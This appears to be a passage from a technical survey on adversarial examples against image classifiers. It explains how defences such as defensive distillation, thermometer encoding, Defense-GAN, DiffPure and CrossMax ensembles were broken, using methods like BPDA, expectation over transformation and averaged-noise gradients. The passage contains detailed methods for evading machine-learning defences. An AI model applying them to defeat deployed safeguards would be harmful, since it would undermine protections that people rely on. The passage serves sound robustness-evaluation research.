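To fix this, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change which label scores highest, so anything that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. With this change and two smaller ones to how the attack picks pixels, they made the distilled network give 96.4% of MNIST digits a chosen wrong label, altering 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

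In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) left out the softmax altogether. To make the network choose a label $t$, they minimised the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

$$\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\big),$$

where $z$ now stands for the logits of the altered image. The expression falls as $t$ catches up with the other labels, and goes on falling until $t$ leads by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, this succeeded on every image they tried, under all three measures of distance. The average $\ell_2$ distance was somewhat larger than for ordinary networks: 2.2 compared with 1.76 on MNIST, and 0.60 compared with 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Even 0.60 amounts to a typical change of under 3 of the 256 brightness levels in each colour value.

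They also repeated the experiment with different temperatures. Papernot and colleagues had found that their attack's success on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature 1 to about 25% at 5 and 0.45% at 100. Against the new attack, temperature had almost no correlation with the distance to an adversarial example (−0.05).

A transfer attack also worked. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and raised $\kappa$ so that the wrong label won by a wide margin. At $\kappa = 40$, nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network. An attacker therefore did not need the distilled network's gradients.

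In the month of the first break, two of distillation's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also cut the success of the fast gradient sign method from 88% to under 1.5%, but they did not discuss the new attack. Carlini and Wagner found that this one-step method kept failing even after they rescaled the logits, and could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that attacks much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the defence and named gradient masking as a cause. Distillation had destroyed the gradients that attacks needed without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at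 1 and adds an extra label for suspicious inputs, and called their tests of it, all on MNIST, preliminary.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues turned to the papers accepted in 2018 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They selected all nine that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof, which excluded two certified defences and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

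Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the conditions its designers had chosen, including the same distance measure and kind of budget. The attacker knew the network, its weights and the defence. If the defence used randomness, the attacker knew how it drew the random values but not which ones it would draw. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, any wrong label counted as a success. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, an attack had to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random, because mistaking one breed of dog for another would prove little. The attacks took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps per image.

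Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which took three forms.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or is wrong because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated or is numerically unstable. Defensive distillation is an example, since its gradients get rounded to zero.

Suppose the defender of the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before computing the score, and the score is still 2. A tiny change to an input almost never changes its rounded value, so every entry of the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves. But if the inputs are spread evenly between rounding thresholds, a change of 0.03, the full budget, carries an input over a threshold about 60% of the time. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 0.05, so the average change is $0.6 \times 0.05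 = 0.03$, the same as without rounding. An attacker who moves every input in the direction that lowers the score can therefore still reduce it by about 3, to −1.

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation to attack defences that block gradients. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the model on the input, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to calculate how each input value affects it. The attacker runs the forward pass through the real defence, but on the backward pass replaces the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth function that approximates it.

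The simplest case is a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it. Call the cleaning step $g$ and the classifier $f$. Cleaning must leave ordinary images recognisable, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat $g$ on the backward pass as the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. At the current attempt $\hat x$ this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

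The attacker computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the cleaned image and uses it to change the original image. In the rounding example, this gradient consists of the classifier's weights, and a single step of 0.03 flips the answer. With deep networks, the direction of each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

The attack must still run the actual defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute on both the forward and backward passes, they were in effect attacking a different model, and the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

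Thermometer encoding, one of the nine, needs a different substitute because it changes the format of the input. It replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds. The encoding is a staircase, so its slope is zero or undefined everywhere. For the entry with threshold $k/l$, where $l$ is the number of levels, Athalye and colleagues used

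$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

on the backward pass. Rounding this up to a whole number gives the real encoding, but before rounding it has a slope of 1 wherever the colour value is above the threshold.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding also introduced an attack for discrete inputs. Under that attack, a model with the encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and 80% when it was also adversarially trained. A later attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The combined model had been trained on examples from the first, comparatively weak attack, and this did not protect it well against a stronger one.

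A gradient can also be wrong without being zero. One of the nine papers proposed detecting adversarial examples with a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, which is based on the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours inside the network. Its designers tried to fool the classifier and the statistic together by gradient descent, but never succeeded. The gradient describes the distances to the current neighbours, but other points become neighbours as the input moves, so the direction is misleading. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and computed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. A detector built on the statistic classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

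### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an input. One of the nine resizes each ImageNet photograph from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame.

An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the network for one image size and position. Each step of the search uses a different size and position, which shifts every pixel relative to the network, so a perturbation that works for one step may have little effect at the next.

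But the attacker doesn't need to predict the random choice. The chance that the defence misclassifies a given image, averaged over all its choices, is a fixed number that depends only on the image, and the attacker can try to raise it. This technique is called Expectation over Transformation. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

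The attacker draws $k$ transformations at every step, computes a gradient for each, and follows the average. Averaging shrinks the parts that differ from draw to draw by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$ and keeps the part that the gradients have in common.

The designers of the resizing defence had attacked it using a small fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images the network originally got right. They thought an attack on many more patterns would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. But there are only 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the attacker needs only a sample of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defence got the image wrong all ten times out of ten.

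Stochastic activation pruning, another of the nine, switches off randomly chosen neurons instead of changing the image. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with many steps, averaged ten gradients at each one, and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that was making the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

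A third defence transformed images in one of five ways, including cropping, JPEG compression and quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Some of these transformations are random, some can't be differentiated, and quilting is both. Athalye and colleagues attacked quilting by averaging over random draws and using a smooth substitute on the backward pass. The strongest versions of the defence kept over 60% accuracy in their designers' tests but none after the attack.

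### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient of a very long computation is often useless even if every step is smooth. An effect that shrinks by 10% at each of 200 steps ends up about a billion times smaller, and one that grows by 10% at each step ends up nearly 200 million times larger.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) proposed a defence of this kind. It uses a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$. To classify an image $x$, the defence searches for the $z$ whose image is closest to $x$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead. The generator is meant to be able to reproduce normal digits but not adversarial noise. The search for $z$ takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points.

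To get the gradient, a white-box attacker has to trace it back through all these steps, which Samangouei and colleagues presented as an advantage. The defended MNIST classifiers kept between 92% and 99% accuracy under several white-box attacks. One classifier's accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 94.7% to 98.8% when the defence took 200 steps instead of 25, and they read this as greater robustness. But black-box attacks with the same budget lowered that classifier's accuracy to between 91% and 93%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so this was a warning sign of masked gradients.

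Reparameterisation avoids the long computation. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a smooth function whose outputs the defence leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can play this role, because the closest generated image to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ for a value that minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

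where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. The gradient passes through the generator only once.

This search found an adversarial example for every image, at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Adversarial digits therefore exist among the images the generator can produce, and a defence that always found the closest generated image would pass them on unchanged.

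The descent in the real Defense-GAN doesn't always reach $G(z)$. It can stop nearby, and that small shift was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which succeeded on only 45% of images. This was the only partial break among the seven, because errors in the defence's own search made it hold up better in practice than it should have in principle.

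Those errors turned out to be random in a way that an attacker can average over. In the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) kept to the same budget of about 4 in $\ell_2$ distance and searched for a $z$ whose image stays misclassified when random noise of a chosen size is added to it. Accuracy fell from 55% to 3%. It fell to 5% with the settings Samangouei and colleagues had recommended, which make the result of the descent vary more between runs.

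PixelDefend, the remaining defence of this type, moves each image towards a more probable nearby image, according to a model that generates pictures pixel by pixel. Its designers dismissed attacks on the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues treated the clean-up step as the identity function on the backward pass and reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

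### Results of the case study

| Defence | Gradient problem | Data and budget | Designers' result | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding* | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Their attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations* | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet, smallest budget the designers tested ($\ell_2$) | Over 60% | 0% |
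| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend* | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN** | Vanishing | MNIST, about 4 ($\ell_2$) | 92–99%, under other budgets | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Claim stood | 47% |
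| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 16% | 15% |

One asterisk marks defences whose designers also proposed combining them with adversarial training. Their figures are for the defence alone, since adversarial training would add robustness. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network. Two asterisks mark Defense-GAN, which would have had 0% accuracy if its search for the closest image had been perfect.

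The accuracy of the local intrinsic dimensionality defence under attack is uncertain. Athalye and colleagues' summary gives 5% at a budget of 0.031, but their appendix gives 2% at the smaller budget of 0.015. A larger budget can't make an attacker's best result worse, so the true accuracy at 0.031 is at most 2%.

Neither of the two defences that held up is designed to obscure gradients. The first is adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues. The second, cascade adversarial training, adds examples computed on an earlier network. Its modest result stood because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack. At the same perturbation budget of 0.015, ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% accuracy, though this result doesn't show whether it withstood later attacks.

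The designers of the local intrinsic dimensionality method told Athalye and colleagues that they had never intended it as a defence. The designers of the input transformations said their method might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. That may well be true, but the defence would then depend on keeping those details secret.

### Hard for standard attacks and easy for informed ones

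The measured risk was low in the designers' tests, but it was 91% or more under the new attacks for six of the seven defences. These attacks took a few thousand gradient steps per image, so the risk against bounded attackers was also high. The defences therefore lacked both computational and existential robustness, and even someone who thinks a defence only has to make adversarial examples hard to compute has to reject them.

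The case study covers only nine papers from one conference, so it doesn't show that every search for adversarial examples is easy for an attacker who knows the defence. Athalye and colleagues report three arguments from these papers for why the search is hard: a gradient attack had failed, would take too much computation or might not converge. None of these resembles a proof that breaking the defence requires solving a problem that many people have already tried and failed to solve.

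The signature check in Garg and colleagues' construction also gives an attacker no useful gradient, so a standard attack on that classifier would stall too. An attacker could treat the check as always passing on the backward pass and find a picture that fools the underlying classifier, but the real check would still reject it. The attacker would then need a smooth substitute for the check that shows which bits of the signature to change, and a substitute that did this reliably would be a method for forging signatures.

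The seven defences had no such protection, because each still had to classify ordinary images correctly. Cleaning has to leave a picture recognisable, so the identity function is a fair substitute for it. A random transformation has to preserve the right answer on nearly every draw, so the gradients from different draws have a lot in common. A search for the closest normal image has to return normal images almost unchanged, so an attacker can start from such images. Each attack exploited a property that the defence needed for its accuracy, much as Adi Shamir exploited the structure that the knapsack cipher needed for decryption. This is a good reason to doubt any defence that puts an awkward step in front of an ordinary classifier, though it doesn't prove that every such defence will fail.

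Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. They write that if an adversarial example takes one second to find on one model and ten seconds on another, the second model is no more robust. That is right for a factor of ten, but it leaves open whether a factor of $2^{100}$ would count as robustness. Cryptographers rely on gaps of that kind, but nobody had shown one for any of these defences.

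## Defences since 2018 that made the search harder

Researchers kept trying to hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks after the failures of 2018. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) stated this aim openly in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They cited studies suggesting that an accurate classifier always has adversarial examples, and asked whether a designer could make them "evasive rather than eliminated". They tried to make the search for adversarial examples fail instead of pursuing existential robustness.

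### k-Winners-Take-All

Most networks pass each layer's outputs through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps the layer's $k$ largest outputs and sets the others to zero. In their most robust networks, $k$ was a tenth of the layer's outputs.

Suppose a layer computes 0.9, 0.8, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.2, and $k$ is 3. It keeps the three largest values and passes on 0.9, 0.8, 0.61, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the fourth value to 0.62, the layer passes on 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.62 and 0. A shift of 0.02 has changed two outputs by about 0.6 each, and the next layer may respond quite differently. A ReLU's output never jumps like this, because it rises from zero when the unit switches on.

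Between two jumps the network is linear and has a gradient, but that gradient doesn't show what happens after the next jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a layer with random weights, the jumps get closer together as the layer gets wider. Training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the input does. In a wide layer, different training images activate almost separate sets of units, and the training loss sums over so many images that a jump on one of them has little effect on the total.

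They also explained why they expected the attacks of 2018 to fail. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation needs a smooth substitute for this function, and they knew of none. Since every layer contains the function, they also expected the errors of any substitute to build up quickly.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. The new function raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 13.1%. With adversarial training, the ReLU network reached 43.6% and the network with the new function reached about 50%.

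In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first ran 400 steps of projected gradient descent on the released models. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a line through an image and saw it flip between levels even when the image changed by less than 0.1%.

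Their solution was to follow the average slope over a whole neighbourhood. If $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input value, the average loss around $x$ is smooth even where the loss itself jumps, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\delta\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

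The right-hand side contains only values of the loss, so an attacker can estimate it without the network's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues used noise as large as the perturbation budget and 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the network without adversarial training and to 0.16% for the one with it.

The new function had therefore made adversarial training almost useless, probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding. Xiao and colleagues had good arguments against following the gradient at a point and against smoothing the function inside each layer, but none against smoothing the loss from outside. A classifier that is accurate on new images must treat similar images alike most of the time, so an attacker can still learn something from its average behaviour over a neighbourhood.

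### Thirteen defences in 2020

k-Winners-Take-All was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, all from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. The table groups the defences by the main reason those attacks failed, though some fit more than one group. Unless it states otherwise, figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

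| Main problem with the designers' attack | Defence | Designers' result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful gradients | k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| Unhelpful gradients | Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Unhelpful gradients | Replacement for cross-entropy in training | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Randomness not averaged out | ME-Net | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
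| Randomness not averaged out | Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% (42.5% without the defence) |
| Unsuitable objective | The Odds are Odd | Detected 71.4% of attacks | Detected none |
| Unsuitable objective | Generative classifier | Above 0% even at a budget of 25/255 | 0% |
| Unsuitable objective | Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30%; 55% | 11%; 37% |
| Unsuitable objective | Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 8.5% or 32% of attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%, with no attack detected, within the designers' own limits |
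| Attack badly run or incomplete | Ensemble diversity | 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 | 0% |
| Attack badly run or incomplete | EMPIR | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Attack badly run or incomplete | Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels needed, about the same as with no defence |
| Attack badly run or incomplete | Temporal dependency, for speech | Many attacks failed even with no limit on the change | All succeeded, with a median change of 46 units (41 without the defence) |

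The error-correcting defence accidentally masked its gradients because its code took a logarithm soon after an exponential, which is mathematically harmless but numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps, switched to a better-behaved loss and restarted the attack several times.

ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers tested it with an attack that used a smooth substitute for the reconstruction, but only one random choice of pixels at each step. An attack that averaged over 40 choices at each step more than halved the accuracy of the version without adversarial training.

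The Odds are Odd is a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how the classifier's scores change. Standard attacks produce images that are classified with abnormally high confidence or lie very close to the boundary between two labels, and the detector flags both. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each altered image match the scores of a real image from another class.

The ensemble defence's designers stopped their attack too early, after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Restarts and a second type of attack brought it to zero.

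Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. But the attacks used only known techniques, and twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed them (the other did not reply). Only k-Winners-Take-All was designed to make the search itself hard. Most of the others appeared robust because earlier attacks on them were done badly, which doesn't show that a competent attacker would struggle.

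### Nine defences that compute at test time

In theory, a defender can gain an advantage by doing extra work after an input arrives. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that try this by adjusting either the image or the network for each input. They compared each with the same classifier without the adjustment. Eight of the nine comparisons used a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the other used 2/255.

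Four defences made an already robust classifier worse, by between 1 and 5.5 percentage points. Their designers had reported between 53% and 66% accuracy, but the new attacks reduced this to between 44% and 61%. The designers had relied largely on transfer attacks, which reuse images made to fool the classifier without the defence. In at least one case, most of these images weren't adversarial, because AutoAttack, a popular package of automated attacks, returns the original image when it fails.

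A fifth defence raised the classifier's confidence in the label it had chosen. This can't correct a wrong label, but it flattens the loss so that many attacks can't use it. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy fell from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the defence.

The last four defences protected classifiers that had little or no robustness of their own. Their reported accuracies of 34.5%, 51%, 65% and 70% fell to 5.6%, 3.7%, 12.6% and 33.7%. The designers of the first had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradient of their optimisation was too hard to compute, but an approximate gradient was enough. The last defence adds noise to the image and then removes it. Its designers had used an approximate gradient although the exact one was available.

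All nine defences required more computation from the defender, between 2 and 518 times as much per image. The one that required the most kept 3.7% accuracy. None gave the defender an advantage over an attacker close to the one a cipher provides.

### Diffusion purification

The noise-removing defence that kept 33.7% was an early relative of DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure uses one to clean an image before classification. It first mixes the possibly altered image $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

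$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

and then runs the diffusion model from that point to remove the noise. A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of normal and adversarial images closer together. Too much noise also destroys whatever the picture shows, so the defender has to find a level in between.

DiffPure normally uses dozens of denoising steps. To get the exact gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through every step, and the standard method stores each step's intermediate results. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2-gigabyte diffusion model for 256-by-256-pixel images, where five steps can take 25 gigabytes of memory.

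Nie and colleagues tested their defence, DiffPure, using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs the same amount of memory however many steps there are, but it doesn't save time. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained models by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet.

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurately a computer solves the equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, avoided it by removing the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. An ordinary gradient computation through this shorter process fits in memory. Its gradients are only approximate, but they worked much better. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's measured accuracy depended heavily on the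 attack:

- 81% when the attacker treated the cleaning step as the identity function;
- 74% with gradients from the adjoint method;
- 64% under AutoAttack with gradients from the shorter process;
- 47% under 200 steps of projected gradient descent with those gradients, averaged over 20 random runs at each step.

A similar diffusion defence fell from 76% to 24%. The identity function was the weakest choice here, although it had been very effective against the cleaning defences of 2018. Croce and colleagues had warned that it can be a poor substitute for a procedure with many iterations.

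Another way around the memory limit is gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. The extra computation takes a modest multiple of the original time. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different diffusion defence, still judged the earlier attacks on DiffPure insufficient, because the shorter process doesn't give the full gradient and attacks on a randomised defence need enough steps and samples.

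In 2025, some evaluators still lacked the hardware to run stronger attacks. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attacked DiffPure on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. With one classifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 65% when the attack ignored the cleaning step and 36% when the attack averaged gradients over that step's randomness. They couldn't run one stronger version because it needed more memory than their hardware had.

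DiffPure has therefore lost much of its reported robustness in these tests, but not all of it. Some of the remaining robustness may be genuine, since adding noise can make a classifier more stable, and some may reflect attacks that are still too weak. The measurements can't separate the two. Either way, attackers are held back by a shortage of memory and processor time, and they can buy more of both.

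### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a cheap defence that initially looked more promising. It classifies an image as follows.

1. Make several copies of the image at different resolutions, add random noise and other small changes, scale them back up and stack them into a single input.
2. Run one network on this input, with a simple classifier attached to each of several layers. Each layer then gives a score to every label.
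3. Combine the scores with an operation called CrossMax. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score. Then, for each label, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it. The final score of a label is its third-highest remaining value.

The designers tested with AutoAttack and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When they altered a blank image to raise the score for a label such as "cat", cat-like features appeared. Researchers had seen this before in robust models, and it suggested that the gradients were informative.

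Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the designers' public code and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. They found that the loss was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random choices or averaged over them. The next table shows how accuracy on 100 test images fell as they improved one of their attacks. The first row is projected gradient descent, and each later row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

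| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

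Zhang and colleagues call removing CrossMax the main trick. They computed adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that simply averaged the layers' scores, then tested them on the real defence. This lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 12 on CIFAR-100, where replacing AutoAttack with a long run of plain projected gradient descent lowered it by 13. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes were made, so the table doesn't show exactly how much robustness each part of the defence seemed to add.

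CrossMax masks gradients because the final score of a label comes from only a few of the layers' scores. The gradient doesn't reflect the other scores, and it changes abruptly whenever the ranking of the layers changes. Averaging the layers' scores instead avoids both problems, but an image that pushes most layers towards a wrong label will usually fool either version.

The first version of the critique contained a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After $k$ stages, the total change could be $k$ times the permitted 8/255, and in practice the perturbations were ten times too large. Fort found the bug. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images and a separate program checks them against the original images and the defence. The corrected version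 also includes results from three other researchers who had attacked the defence independently.

The corrected results cover only models that the public code can produce, because the designers didn't release their larger models or their adversarially trained ones.

### A front end that masked gradients by accident

A network can hide its gradients even when every part of it is differentiable. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small, fully differentiable image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end had a direct connection from input to output, which designers normally add to help gradients flow. The classifier stayed fixed while the front end received at most one pass of adversarial training, with a very low learning rate.

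On CIFAR-10, the combined front end and classifier kept its 91% accuracy on normal images and had 88% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent with five restarts, compared with 0% for the classifier alone. But the front end barely changed the image, so Boytsov and colleagues ignored it when computing gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. A separate black-box attack, which needs only the model's scores, reduced accuracy to 1%.

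They could weaken the black-box attack too, by choosing at random among three such models for each query. With classifiers that had already had some adversarial training, this combination kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples computed on the classifiers without their front ends reduced it to 18.2%. The measured figure was far above any entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. (RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, partly for this reason.)

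Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found none, but they don't fully explain why the gradients became so unhelpful. Their result weakens the common argument that a defence must be robust if it is fully differentiable and gradient attacks fail against it. It also shows that a search can fail without anything resembling a hard mathematical problem.

### Adversarial training as a control

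Adversarial training is a useful control for testing whether stronger attacks break obfuscated defences in particular or all models. It changes the model's predictions near the training images and leaves gradient attacks usable. Stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of adversarially trained models, but usually by a few percentage points. Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained ReLU network, for example, had 46.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 43.6% under the strongest of their attacks. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% for another model with an attack that uses only labels, and 63.7% with a gradient attack.

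Adversarially trained models also behave as models with informative gradients should. Boytsov and colleagues attacked three of them with real gradients and with gradients estimated from the models' outputs. The real gradients lowered accuracy further each time, to between 42% and 53%, compared with 53% to 65% for the estimates. Accuracy fell quickly as the attack budget grew. By contrast, the models with the accidental front end still classified some images correctly when the attacker could change every pixel to any value, although an effective attack with that much freedom would make a model misclassify every image.

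The best results have improved even as attacks became stronger. In the 2018 case study, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. By 2024, according to Boytsov and colleagues, the best RobustBench entries had reached 66.6% at the same budget, or 71.1% with extra training data. On CIFAR-100, the best entries reached 36.9%, or 42.7% with extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the best reached 59.6%.

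These models are far from existential robustness. The model that classified 71.1% of test images correctly under attack classified 93.3% correctly when they were unaltered, so attackers could find adversarial examples for more than a fifth of all test images.

### Gradients that disagree

In 2025, Guesmi and Shafique proposed DRIFT, a defence that makes the search harder in a way they distinguish from masking. It places four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and chooses among them at random. Training pushes the filters to agree on the label of a normal image but to have gradients that point in unrelated directions. An attacker who averages these gradients should get a confused signal.

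In the DRIFT paper's own adaptive tests on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, four classifiers with DRIFT kept between 48% and 57% accuracy under projected gradient descent with averaging, and between 48% and 55% under AutoAttack. Without the training terms that separate the gradients, accuracy under the first attack was below 10%. Treating the filters as the identity function, which had broken the accidental front end, was less effective than using the real gradients. These results make DRIFT the best candidate here for a defence that resists adaptive attack by making gradients less useful.

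DRIFT may be less robust than reported. Its designers ran the attacks themselves, as designers had for all the broken defences, and used only 40 steps. They checked that the gradients matched the measured slope of the loss and neither vanished nor exploded, but a differentiable model can pass such checks and still have gradients that mislead an attacker. The comparison also favours DRIFT, because one adversarially trained model in it had 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best model on RobustBench had 59.6% at the same budget.

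According to their theorem, an adversarial example computed for one filter is unlikely to fool the others if the gradients are unrelated. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who targets all four filters together. Suppose the four gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other. A step along their average still raises the loss for every filter, at $1/\sqrt{4}$, or half, the rate of an equally long step aimed at that filter alone. To a first approximation, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large. That would be a real gain in robustness, but it wouldn't make the search infeasible.

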